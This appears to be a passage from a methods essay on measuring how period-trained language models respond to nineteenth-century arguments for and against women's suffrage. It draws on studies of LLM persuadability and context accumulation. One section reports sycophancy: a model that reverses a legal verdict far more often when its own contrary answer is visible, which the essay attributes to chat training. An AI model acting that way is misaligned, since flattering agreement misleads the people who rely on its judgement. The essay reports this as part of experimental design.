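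The argument from physical force was harder to pair well. Its crude form is that women cannot fight for their country and so should not vote. This was common enough that the *Women's Suffrage Journal* answered it in July 1889, in a leading article called "Why Women do not Fight". The crude form is easy to rebut, since old men, invalids and clergymen voted without fighting, and women paid taxes for the army.

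A better version of the argument concerns law enforcement. It holds that a law works only if the people able to resist it accept it, and that those people are men. If a majority made up largely of women outvoted a majority of men on something men cared about deeply, the law might be unenforceable. Pointing to elderly voters does not answer this, and the stronger reply is that men and women would seldom vote as opposing blocs. Mill had expected women to vote much like men of their own class, except where women's own interests were at stake, which was where he thought they most needed the vote. An experimenter who paired the better version with the reply to the crude one would unfairly favour the suffragists.

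Almroth Wright, a leading bacteriologist, combined the argument from force with an attack on women's minds in *The Unexpurgated Case Against Woman Suffrage* (1913). He wrote that women reasoned from emotion and from single cases, could not be impartial, and cared more for individuals than for the public good. He concluded that they would be bad voters even if they could back their votes with force. In a letter to *The Times* the year before, he had blamed the militant campaign largely on mental disorder and the number of unmarried women. The best-known response to that letter was a satire by Clementine Churchill, Winston Churchill's wife, which asked whether women should be abolished altogether. The satire exposed Wright's contempt without testing his evidence. Mill had already challenged that kind of evidence in 1869, when he argued that women raised in subordination could not show what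 women are by nature.

Opponents also argued that women did not want the vote, and could cite women who said so. In America, Susan Fenimore Cooper's *Female Suffrage* (1870) opposed it on the grounds of women's physical weakness, a lesser intellectual inferiority and the teaching of Christianity. In Britain, a Mrs Chapman wrote that women as a rule had no strong desire for the vote. Fawcett replied in the *Nineteenth Century* with a long list of notable women who did, as the *Hawke's Bay Herald* reported in *Women's Suffrage* (1886). The list proves that some distinguished women wanted the vote, which Chapman had not denied. Neither the list nor the rival signatures of 1889 show what most women thought.

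Mill's answer is more useful because it doesn't depend on how many women said they wanted the vote. He pointed out that women had good reason to keep quiet about their wishes while they lived in the power of the men they would be complaining about. And if the vote is a means of self-protection, one woman's indifference is no reason to deny it to another. Opponents could still reply that the change would affect every woman, including those who did not want it.

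Some opponents changed their minds. Creighton, who had written the rejoinder to Fawcett and Dilke, declared her support for women's suffrage in 1906, so a model with a 1913 cutoff may have learned from both her rejoinder and reports of her conversion.

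## Showing arguments one at a time or in a growing series

After cutting the excerpts to length, the researcher has to decide how many to show the model before it answers. In single exposure, the researcher shows one argument, reads the stance score and clears the context before showing the next. In cumulative exposure, the researcher shows the first argument, then the first and second together, and so on until the context contains the whole series.

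### The case for a fresh context

Single exposure makes it easy to identify what caused a shift. If Fawcett's *Home and Politics* moves TypewriterLM from 0.30 to 0.38 in an otherwise empty context, no earlier pamphlet can have contributed. The address still needs its control text, but the whole context window is available for it, and there are no order effects to account for. Single exposure also requires little compute, since twenty arguments need only twenty runs and a baseline.

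Clearing the context between arguments only partly isolates them, because the model keeps what it learned in training. A model that already knows the suffrage debate may fill in premises that a page of Mill leaves out.

A bigger problem is that adding up the shifts from single arguments can overstate their combined effect. Suppose two excerpts both argue that women pay taxes and so deserve a vote, and each produces a shift of +0.06 when shown alone. Together they may still produce only +0.06, because the second repeats the first. Adding the single shifts would give +0.12, twice the combined effect.

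### Arguments that need each other

The usual argument for a series is that people at the time encountered reform arguments gradually. Hardly anyone encountered the case for women's suffrage in a single pamphlet. Subscribers to the *Women's Suffrage Journal* read it in monthly instalments, with time in between to forget, argue and watch events.

This is a weak reason to prefer a series in the context window. All the texts are in the context at once, and nothing happens between one and the next. The closest thing the model has to years of gradual exposure is its training, which ends before the experiment begins.

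A better reason to show arguments in a growing series is that some reform arguments depend on each other. A reader could accept Mill's argument from self-protection and still think that a husband's vote protects his wife. A reader could also accept William Thompson's point that spouses' interests often conflict, and conclude only that the country needed better marriage laws. Someone who accepts both arguments would find it much harder to justify refusing women the vote.

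In invented numbers, suppose the model starts at 0.30. It stays at 0.30 after Mill alone and at 0.30 after Thompson alone, but rises to 0.50 after both. Single exposure would report two useless arguments. The quantity it misses is the interaction, the part of the joint shift that the separate shifts do not account for:

interaction = shift from both − shift from Mill − shift from Thompson = 0.20 − 0 − 0 = 0.20

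A growing series would show the 0.20 gain, but all of it would appear to come from whichever text came second. If Mill comes first, the score stays flat until Thompson is added, so Thompson seems to have caused the whole gain. In the reverse order, Mill seems to have caused it. A researcher who ran only one order and reported the gain at each step would rank one argument clearly above the other, but only because of the order in which they were shown.

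Whether two arguments interact also depends on the scale. Suppose a model starts at 0.10 and each of two arguments triples the odds of support. Either one alone raises the score to 0.25, and both together raise it to 0.50. In raw support, the joint shift of 0.40 is 0.10 more than the sum of the two separate shifts of 0.15, which looks like an interaction. In log-odds there is no interaction, because the second argument adds the same amount as it would alone. A claim that two arguments work only together is much safer if it holds on both scales, as it does for Mill and Thompson in the example above.

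### Sharing out the credit

One remedy is to run the series in many orders and average each argument's marginal effect, which is the score just after the argument appears minus the score just before. The average over every possible order is the argument's Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members.

Suppose the researcher includes a third text in the example, a report that New Zealand's women have voted since 1893 without disaster, and this text adds 0.06 wherever it appears. The three texts have six possible orders.

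| Order shown | Mill's marginal effect | Thompson's | New Zealand's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill, Thompson, New Zealand | 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Mill, New Zealand, Thompson | 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Thompson, Mill, New Zealand | 0.20 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Thompson, New Zealand, Mill | 0.20 | 0 | 0.06 |
| New Zealand, Mill, Thompson | 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| New Zealand, Thompson, Mill | 0.20 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

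The averages add up to 0.26, the shift from all three texts together, so the method divides exactly that shift among the texts.

The number of contexts to test grows quickly with the number of arguments. Ten arguments would need 1,024 contexts, one for each possible selection, if order made no difference. Because a language model may respond differently to the same texts in a different order, through primacy or recency, the researcher has to treat each ordering of each selection as a separate context. That makes 16 contexts for three arguments, 13,700 for seven and nearly ten million for ten.

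Sampling random orders makes this manageable. With 200 orders of ten arguments, the researcher needs about 2,000 readings, plus the baseline. This is feasible on a small model, even when repeated for several wordings of the question. If an argument's marginal effect varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.10, its average over 200 orders has a standard error of about 0.007.

Mill's text added either 0 or 0.20 in every run, never its Shapley value of 0.10, so a researcher should report the interactions next to the averages. A Shapley value also depends on which other texts are in the set. If a second excerpt making Thompson's point were added to the set of Mill and Thompson, Thompson's share would fall from 0.10 to about 0.03.

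### What a list of arguments does to a modern model

These examples show what could happen, and the nearest evidence on whether it does comes from modern chat models. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) assembled 30 controversial questions about history, politics and religion, along with 132 one-sentence arguments. All the arguments for a given question supported the same answer. One question was whether the Great Schism, the medieval split between the Eastern and Western churches, was a good religious event. Five models each answered the questions first without arguments and then with all the arguments for the question being asked.

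Cisneros-Velarde presented the arguments in two formats. The list format put them together in one paragraph. The dialogue format turned each argument into a question, followed by "yes" or "I agree", as if the model had already given that answer. The table shows the number of questions, out of 30, on which a model's majority answer favoured the side the arguments supported.

| Model | Yes/no: no arguments | Dialogue | List | Agree/disagree: no arguments | Dialogue | List |
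|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 5 | 18 | 1 | 17 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 13 | 13 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7 | 11 | 13 | 0 | 12 | 3 |

Support rose in every cell of the table, although most answers that began as negative or neutral stayed that way. Cisneros-Velarde concludes that the dialogue suits agree/disagree questions, which ask for a personal view, and the list suits yes/no questions. The table supports this only loosely, since on agree/disagree questions the dialogue did better for just three of the five models, and the list did much better for Mistral 7B.

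Part of the list's biggest advantage, gpt-oss-120b's 18 against 5, may come from telling the model the answer. The printed example of the yes/no list ends by asserting the conclusion, that the Great Schism was a good religious event, just before asking whether it was. The printed example of the agree/disagree list leaves that sentence out. This explanation depends on the other yes/no lists following the same pattern.

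The wording of the question could also nearly eliminate the effect. When Cisneros-Velarde stated the conclusion, added "Right?" and asked for a yes or no, all five models gave neutral answers to all 30 questions, and the arguments barely changed the answers.

The study found no steady trend with the number of arguments. A model's answer could change on questions with three arguments and on questions with seven. This is weak evidence that extra arguments add nothing, because the number of arguments varied only between questions. Ten questions had three arguments and only three had seven, and the questions with seven may have been harder. A proper test would show a model one, two, three and then more arguments on the same question. The study also counted majority answers, so a model that went from 10 percent support to 45 percent would count as unchanged, a problem the stance score avoids.

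The larger models were clearly responding to the content of the arguments. Cisneros-Velarde tested this by replacing each question's arguments with ones from other questions. For gpt-oss-120b with the yes/no list, support fell from 18 questions to 6 when the new arguments came from the same class of topic, and to 5 when they came from another class.

The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, responded differently. Under the yes/no dialogue, it favoured the target side on 11 questions with the right arguments, 11 with arguments from the same class and 10 with arguments from a different class. It seems to have said "yes" mostly because the dialogue showed it saying "yes" before. On agree/disagree questions, the published figures for Gemma and Mistral are identical to two decimal places before and after the same-class swap, which may be a copying error. Since period-trained models are closer in capability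 to Gemma 3 4B than to gpt-oss-120b, any series shown to them needs a matching series of irrelevant arguments as a control.

The study also does not cover slavery or suffrage. Cisneros-Velarde avoided topics with a strong moral component, partly because arguments for one side of such questions are hard to find, though nineteenth-century writers produced many of them.

### Long reading and long conversation

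Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied much longer exposure, including on moral questions. They asked a model a question, gave it one of four tasks that filled its context, and asked again. In debate, two models with opposing views tried to convince each other. In persuasion, one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's answer with an assigned technique, such as supplying facts or evoking empathy. In reading, the model received long extracts from political books and documents. In research, it looked up material on those works itself.

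They measured both stated belief (the side the model picks when asked) and behaviour (the side its actions imply). The table gives the percentage that shifted for each, in that order. The persuasion figures are for the technique of supplying facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
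| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

The table can't show whether conversation moves models more than reading does, because the questions differed. Debate and persuasion used moral dilemmas and safety queries chosen because models disagreed about them, while reading and research used 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. The table also has no column for asking twice with nothing in between, which would show how often models change their answers by chance.

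More exposure did not always change the models more. Geng and colleagues gave models 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens from four works. With the two conservative works, the shift generally grew as the reading got longer. With the two progressive works, the models either moved early or hardly moved at all. The researchers point out that the models started out progressive, so they had more room to move the other way. Conversely, if a model with a 1913 cutoff starts out against women's suffrage, a growing series of suffragist texts could move it further than an equally long series from their opponents. That difference would reflect the model's starting position more than the arguments themselves.

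With persuasion, by contrast, the stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed early and then levelled off over two to ten rounds, while their behaviour kept changing. Later arguments may therefore still have an effect even if a stance score stops rising after the third.

But behaviour is harder to interpret. In one test, a model acting as a border officer refused entry to an applicant whose documents were missing. A second model recorded this as support for stricter immigration controls, though the officer may just have been following the rules. Period-trained models also cannot use software tools, so a rough substitute would be to give the model the minutes of a fictional committee and note whether it predicts that a member will vote for or against a suffrage petition.

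Geng's team blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey question and had models read what was left. After conservative reading, Grok 4's shift stayed between 83 and 90 percent whether the team removed 10 sentences or 200. DeepSeek V3.1's shift fell from about 17 percent to 7 percent when they removed 200. The team found no consistent direction across the tests and attributes the shifts mainly to the broad framing of the whole text, which is awkward for anyone studying individual arguments.

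Differences in the materials explain much of why this result seems to conflict with Cisneros-Velarde's swaps, where content mattered a great deal. A one-sentence argument contains little besides its content. A political book with 200 sentences missing still shows the author's politics throughout, and a model can use them to predict what the author would say about gun control. The reading task also required the model to summarise the parts that captured the spirit of the document, so each model restated the author's outlook in its own words before answering.

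Excerpts from Mill or Stringfellow lie between these extremes. A long series from one author might shift a model's answers by establishing who is speaking, regardless of the arguments. To test for this, a researcher could show the model the same amount of Mill's writing on an unrelated subject, such as the currency, and measure how much of the shift remains.

### One block, successive turns or further training

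There are three ways to show the model a series of arguments. The simplest is to put the texts one after another in a single block, with the question at the end. A base model can handle this because it only has to continue a document. But each text adds length as well as argument, so a change in score after the fifth text may reflect 1,500 words of context rather than the fifth argument. Filler of equal length can control for this. The model may also treat the block as one document by one campaigner, which makes it more likely to continue in that voice. Headings with different authors and dates should reduce this effect.

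With successive turns, the model replies after each text. This looks more like a reader thinking things over, but the replies become part of the context, so the model responds to itself as well as to the suffragists. It also requires a chat model. *talkie 1930 13b base hf* notes that the base version has no chat template, the fixed layout that separates one speaker's words from another's. Turn-by-turn delivery would therefore rely on the part of talkie that Levine and colleagues trained with Claude's help. Luo and colleagues built a less contaminated training set for TypewriterLM, but it includes only 30 longer dialogues, which is not many for learning how a conversation works. Half come from older literature and catechisms, and half from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864 with the speeches left unchanged.

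Models also use information less well when it arrives over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, a simulated user asks how long a boy needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he makes in an hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt. Across 15 models and six tasks, performance fell by an average of 39 percent when the pieces arrived over several turns. When the same pieces arrived together as a list, models kept 95.1 percent of their original performance on average, though some smaller models kept only 86 to 92 percent.

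The loss came mostly from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues found that the gap between a model's best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled, while its best attempts got only about 16 percent worse. Models answered before they had enough information, then relied on their early answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to the middle ones. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn recovered only part of the loss.

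The 39 percent figure does not apply to an exposure experiment. An arithmetic problem with a number missing can't be solved yet, whereas one suffrage argument is enough to form a view on, and picking "yes" or "no" is much easier than writing a program. But the causes behind the figure still apply. A model that has written three paragraphs against women's suffrage in reply to the first text will still have those paragraphs in its context when it reads the second. If its replies vary from run to run, everything after them will vary too, and the researcher will need many more runs to detect a small shift.

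The third way is to train the model further on the reform texts, which changes its parameters, and then ask the question in an empty context. This comes closest to years of reading, because the model can answer without the texts in its context. It also has no length limit. Training a copy of the model keeps the original unchanged for the next test.

It is hard to decide how much to train the model on each text. TypewriterLM's original training processed about 140 billion tokens, so a pamphlet of 10,000 tokens is one part in 14 million. Training on it once at the original settings would have almost no effect. The researcher has to repeat the pamphlet or increase the effect of each pass, and no historical fact determines by how much. With enough repetition, almost any text should move the model, but the model will also start to write like that text and may lose other abilities. Training equally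 on opposing texts and on unrelated texts of the same date would show how much of the change comes from the training itself rather than from the pamphlet's argument. Even then, a result such as "ten passes of Mill moved the model by 0.20" depends on the number of passes as much as on Mill's text.

The block is the best choice for a first experiment. It also works for a growing series, because the researcher can build a separate block for each stage, with the first text in one fresh context, the first two in the next, and so on. The model doesn't have to hold a conversation, and none of its own words enter the context.

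### Asking for a verdict along the way

If a researcher asks for the model's verdict after every text in a growing series and leaves the answers in place, the earlier answers can affect later ones. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, gave them advice supposedly from another model, and let them answer again. The models could see their first answer in half of the conditions, and "xx" replaced it in the other half. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5 percent of trials when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and no advice opposed it, the model never changed it.

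Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave advice against their answer too much weight compared with advice for it. A visible "no" makes the model stick to "no", but a suffragist text that contradicts it may have more effect than it should. The latitude test can't show which effect would be stronger on a moral question, but it does show that leaving the answer in view is itself an experimental treatment.

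Written verdicts also lose information. A model with a stance score of 0.49 and a model with a score of 0.10 will both usually write "no", so the next text follows the same word in both cases. A base model is also more likely to repeat its answer because a fifth "no" is the obvious continuation of a document in which the same question has already been followed by "no" four times.

To keep a model's earlier answers from influencing its later ones, the researcher can do as Kumaran's team did and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after each text, then delete the question before adding the next text. A second version that keeps the answers in the context could also be interesting, since many politicians of the period had publicly committed themselves before they heard the other side. It should be a separate condition with its own results.

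### Fitting a series into a small window

The context window limits some of these choices. Talkie's window has room for about five arguments of 300 words each, plus the question. Geng's shortest reading, at 5,000 tokens, is more than twice as long as that window. TypewriterLM's larger window could hold that reading but not the 20,000-token version, so nobody can repeat Geng's test of reading length on either model.

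Conversation uses up the context window even faster. Five arguments of 300 tokens each take 1,500 tokens when shown together. If the researcher repeats all the earlier arguments at every turn, as Laban's team did in one of its remedies, the same five take 4,500 tokens, not counting the model's replies. When a series exceeds the window, software often drops the oldest text without warning. The model then answers from the latest arguments alone, and the result looks like a recency effect.

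Shortening each argument makes room for more, but a series of ten would then differ from a series of five in the length of its arguments as well as their number. The researcher should cut all excerpts to the length that the longest series allows and use the same excerpts for single exposure. *MT-OSC*, by Singh, Tu and colleagues, automatically condenses a chatbot's earlier conversation as it grows. In an exposure experiment, a modern model writing the summaries would put modern words into the context, and a period-trained model would probably write poor ones. Cutting by hand, using only the original author's sentences, is slower but keeps the text within its period.

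## Pairing each argument with a rebuttal of its time

A series of suffragist texts presents only one side, however carefully a researcher cuts and controls it. Suppose the series moves TypewriterLM from 0.30 to 0.45, and an equally long series from Ward, Wright and their allies moves it from 0.30 to 0.15. The first result is then much less interesting, because the model moves toward whichever side it was just shown. With one-sided exposure, which shows arguments for only one answer, a researcher cannot tell whether the argument is good or the model simply agrees with whatever it reads. Two-sided exposure puts arguments for both answers in the context, so the model cannot agree with all of them.

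### Evidence that an advocate picked

A reader who weighs arguments sensibly can still reach the wrong conclusion from one side's texts, because an advocate chooses what to show. Suppose ten considerations bear on votes for women, and each independently favours reform with probability 0.6 if reform is right and 0.4 if it is wrong. A suffragist shows a reader three that favour reform.

A careless reader treats the three considerations as a random sample. Each then multiplies the odds that reform is right by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, so together they multiply the odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4. If this reader began with a probability of 0.30, it would rise to 0.59.

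A careful reader knows that the suffragist searched all ten texts for three favourable ones, and so learns only that at least three existed. That was likely in any case, with a probability of 0.988 if reform is right and 0.833 if it is wrong. The odds that reform is right therefore grow by a factor of 0.988 / 0.833, or about 1.2. After seeing the same three texts, this reader raises the probability that reform is right from 0.30 to 0.34.

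A suspicious reader might also reason that the suffragist was free to show every favourable consideration but stopped at three, so the other seven presumably favour the opponents. The odds should then fall to a fifth of what they were. An advocate who expects such readers does best to show everything favourable. Economists call this "unraveling". *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) credits the result to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, in which the advocate ends up revealing the whole truth. The suspicion is unjustified, though, if the advocate only had room for three texts, as is normally the case with a small context window.

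Both the careful and the suspicious reader need to know how much evidence the advocate had to choose from. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) analyses readers who cannot check what an advocate left out or how much the advocate had seen, and concludes that this makes the reported evidence harder to interpret. A language model is in the same position, because its context doesn't show how many pamphlets the researcher passed over.

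Many people behave like the careless reader. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes an experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke in which most subjects either ignored selection completely or corrected for it completely, and no sizeable group fell in between. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites other experiments that found people were not sceptical enough and partly neglected selection. It is an open question whether a period-trained model corrects for selection at all.

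Paul Milgrom and John Roberts found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that a sophisticated reader who understands an advocate's interests may not need a second advocate. Competition between advocates does not in general protect an unsophisticated reader, who does not correct for the advocates' interests, but it can when those interests are sufficiently opposed.

In the example of the ten considerations, suppose an opponent of suffrage now adds three that count against it. The careless reader multiplies the odds by 3.4, divides them by 3.4, and returns to 0.30. The careful reader also returns to 0.30, because finding at least three considerations on each side is equally likely whether reform is right or wrong. The opponent's additions correct the careless reader's estimate, but that reader still doesn't account for how the considerations were selected.

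Equal numbers can also hide an imbalance. If eight of the ten considerations favour reform, the opponent has only two to show. The careful reader notices that a third is missing, infers the eight-to-two split and multiplies the odds by 11.4, while the careless reader counts three against two and multiplies them by 1.5. A researcher who adds a feeble third rebuttal so that every argument has one removes the clue the careful reader relies on.

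Competition also does not always bring out more information. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) lists Milgrom and Roberts among the papers where it does and cites others where it has the opposite effect. In an exposure experiment, however, the researcher chooses the arguments for both sides and so takes on the selection problem.

### What two-sided messages do to people

Most experiments on people have tested a single speaker who wants one outcome and either ignores opposing arguments or mentions them. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, summarises his 1999 meta-analysis of such experiments. In 42 studies, messages that raised opposing arguments and refuted them were slightly more persuasive than messages that ignored them, with an average correlation of 0.08. In 65 studies, messages that mentioned opposing arguments without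 refuting them were slightly less persuasive than messages that ignored them, with an average correlation of −0.05.

*Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) had already found this ranking in an experiment with 17 messages, and Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis found it again. But the differences are small. If half of all readers were persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that about 54 percent were persuaded after the refuting message and 46 percent after the one-sided message.

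They are also inconsistent across studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, pooled all 107 results without separating refutation from mere mention and found an average effect of −0.002. They estimated that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −0.277 to 0.273. By comparison, the average effect of using strong arguments rather than weak ones was 0.190. "Two-sided" is therefore too loose a label for an experimental condition, since an average near zero can combine positive and negative effects.

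These studies apply most directly to reform texts that answer objections themselves. They are less relevant to a pair of opposing texts by Ward and Fawcett, because neither writer is trying to make the pair as a whole persuasive.

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), the psychologist William McGuire tested how reading arguments on both sides affects a belief. In the experiment, 168 students read 600-word messages about health beliefs that hardly anyone disputed, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. A supportive defence gave two reasons for the belief. A refutational defence raised two objections and answered them. An attack argued against the belief, using either those objections or new ones. Students who read neither a defence nor an attack rated their belief at 12.44 on a 15-point scale. The table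 gives the ratings of students who read the defence first and the attack second.

| Defence | After an attack with the answered objections | After an attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supportive only | does not apply | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refuting an objection protected the belief almost completely against that objection but gave no protection against a new one. Students who read both defences resisted either attack.

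Supportive reasons raised belief to 13.48 when no attack followed, and refutation did not raise it at all, but supportive reasons gave the least protection against an attack. A researcher who measured belief only once, straight after a reform text, would make the mistake of ranking texts by their immediate effect. A second measurement, after the rebuttal, would show how much of the shift remains.

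*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment, which had a gap of days between defence and attack, with 679 Dutch students. After the attack, belief fell by 1.40 points among those who had read refutations, 2.40 among those who had read supportive reasons and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. The advantage of refutation over support was a little more than half a standard deviation, but it was less certain on each topic separately. For the belief that antibiotics have benefited mankind, refutation was not significantly better than reading nothing.

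McGuire thought that an answered objection makes people realise their belief is vulnerable and prompts them to look for reasons to support it, which takes time. In two earlier studies, with gaps of two days and a week, refutation also protected beliefs against new objections. A model has no such gap between texts in its context, so the single-session experiment in the table is the better guide to what might happen in a context window.

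McGuire also warned that the findings might not extend to controversial beliefs, whose holders already know that they face opposition. In 1913, support for women's suffrage was such a belief. All the existing English models were trained on text that runs past abolition, so for them the belief that slavery is wrong may be closer to McGuire's undisputed beliefs. A proslavery text would then serve as the attack.

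### Twenty judges hear one advocate or two

The best evidence on how language models respond to hearing one side of an argument, compared with both, comes from law. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The dissent in each case showed that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer.

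GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote two arguments of up to 300 words for each side of every case, one from the facts alone and one with a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, which produced 1,200 arguments in total. Twenty judge configurations, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning, then decided the cases. In each of about 24,000 trials, the judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, each written by a different advocate.

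Advocates argued randomly assigned sides, so each would win about half the time if the judge ignored the arguments. Suttle and Lillis measured persuadability as how far win rates were from 50 percent. In all 20 configurations, the difference was larger than chance would explain. When GPT-5.1 faced GPT-4o, usually the most one-sided pairing, some judges sided with GPT-5.1 about 90 percent of the time.

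In the one-advocate test, each judge first decided without any arguments, then saw GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result. In one version, the judge could also see its own earlier answer. The table shows eight of the 20 configurations. The two-advocate column gives the average win rate of the better-performing advocate in each pairing, when the advocates worked from the facts alone.

| Judge | Two advocates: better advocate wins | One advocate: judge changes its answer | One advocate, earlier answer visible |
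|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 60% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 69% | 74% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 70% | 93% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 62% | 72% | 78% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 62% | 75% | 90% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-nano looked equally firm when two advocates argued opposing sides. When there was only one advocate, GPT-5.1 changed its answer in 17 percent of trials and GPT-5-nano in 82 percent.

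Suttle and Lillis attribute this to a difference between the two tests. A judge can accept a single argument without evaluating it, but to side with the better of two arguments, it has to tell which one is better. A judge that cannot do this will find both about equally convincing and choose at random or by some irrelevant feature, such as which argument came first. Each advocate then wins about half the time, as it would before a judge with settled views.

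Two further results support this reading for GPT-5-nano. A judge with views of its own should favour a particular party in most cases, whoever argues for it. Claude Sonnet did so in 13 of the 15 cases and GPT-5-nano in eight. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed GPT-5-nano's verdict in 58 percent of trials.

The measure also makes a random judge look slightly persuadable, because it always counts the advocate who did better. With about 100 trials per pairing, a judge that tossed a coin would score around 54 percent, so GPT-5-nano's 59 percent is only about 5 points above a random score.

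The explanation does not fit every small model. Qwen3-8B favoured one party in nine to 11 of the 15 cases, depending on its settings and the version of the arguments, and Suttle and Lillis think it is probably firmer than the larger Qwen3-32B. Some of GPT-5-nano's changes of answer would also have happened without any arguments, since it gave its usual answer to a case only 72 percent of the time when it was shown none.

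What counts as a "better" argument is also uncertain. The judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 comparisons. A small judge that fails to prefer GPT-5.1 may be failing to detect real differences in legal quality, or its preferences may differ from those of the larger models.

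Claude Sonnet's results show a separate danger of one-sided exposure. It changed its answer in 11 percent of trials when it saw only the opposing argument, and in 55 percent when it could also see the contrary answer it had just given. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that models acquire in chat training. Two advocates don't give the model a single user position to agree with. The result is another reason to use a base model.

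### When a small model looks firm

TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B are both closer in size to Qwen3-8B than to any of the large judges. So if either model's position on suffrage is the same after an argument and its rebuttal as it was before, the researcher should not conclude that the model judged the two equally strong, or that its position is hard to change.

When stance is measured from probabilities, it is harder to notice that a model cannot compare two arguments. GPT-5-nano's verdicts varied from run to run, which was a sign of the problem. A stance score is always the same for the same context, so the problem shows only when the researcher changes the context.

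The most informative change is to swap a good rebuttal for one that misses the point. Bright's claim that men in Parliament already protected women addresses Mill's argument from self-protection, but Wright's claim that women reason from emotion misses it, because Mill's argument doesn't depend on women's abilities. Two models might respond as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Texts in the context | Model A | Model B |
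|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mill | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bright | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Wright | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mill and Bright | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Mill and Wright | 0.44 | 0.31 |

The two models' results match in every row except the last. Model A gives Wright less weight when the argument to be answered is Mill's. Model B responds to any anti-suffrage text in the same way, and its 0.31 after Mill and Bright is the sum of Mill's effect and Bright's opposing one. A researcher who ran only the pair with Bright could not tell the models apart.

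The test needs several such swaps. The excerpts should be similar in length and also in tone, since Wright is much ruder than Bright. A model that passes is at least somewhat sensitive to whether a reply is relevant. If it fails, its two-sided scores are weak evidence about the arguments, and researchers can at most use its one-sided shifts, compared with the shifts that irrelevant texts produce.

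### Counting the period's opinion twice

A serious objection to adding any rebuttal is that training has already influenced how a period-trained model responds to reform arguments. If the books and newspapers in its training text were full of opposition to women's suffrage, that opposition helped shape its baseline of 0.30. Showing the model Ward's Appeal next to Fawcett's reply would then count Ward's side twice, once in the parameters and once in the context. On this view, showing the model only the reform argument already tests that argument against everything the model has learned.

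Suppose Fawcett's text raises the model's score from 0.30 to 0.46, and Ward's brings it back to 0.30. If Ward only repeats views that the baseline already reflects, an ideal reader would learn nothing from her and stay at 0.46. The researcher would report that Fawcett's argument had failed, when the score fell only because the model was shown a familiar view again.

The objection applies to both sides, which weakens it. A model with a 1913 cutoff was also trained on decades of suffragist writing, so Fawcett's arguments are already familiar to it too. Double counting favours the opponents only when their side is more familiar to the model than the reform text, which is most likely when the researcher has chosen an obscure reform text or held it out of training. On slavery, the bias may even favour the reformer, since an abolitionist's argument may repeat the default view of the existing English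 models.

A researcher can also measure the problem by showing the rebuttal alone. Here are two invented patterns.

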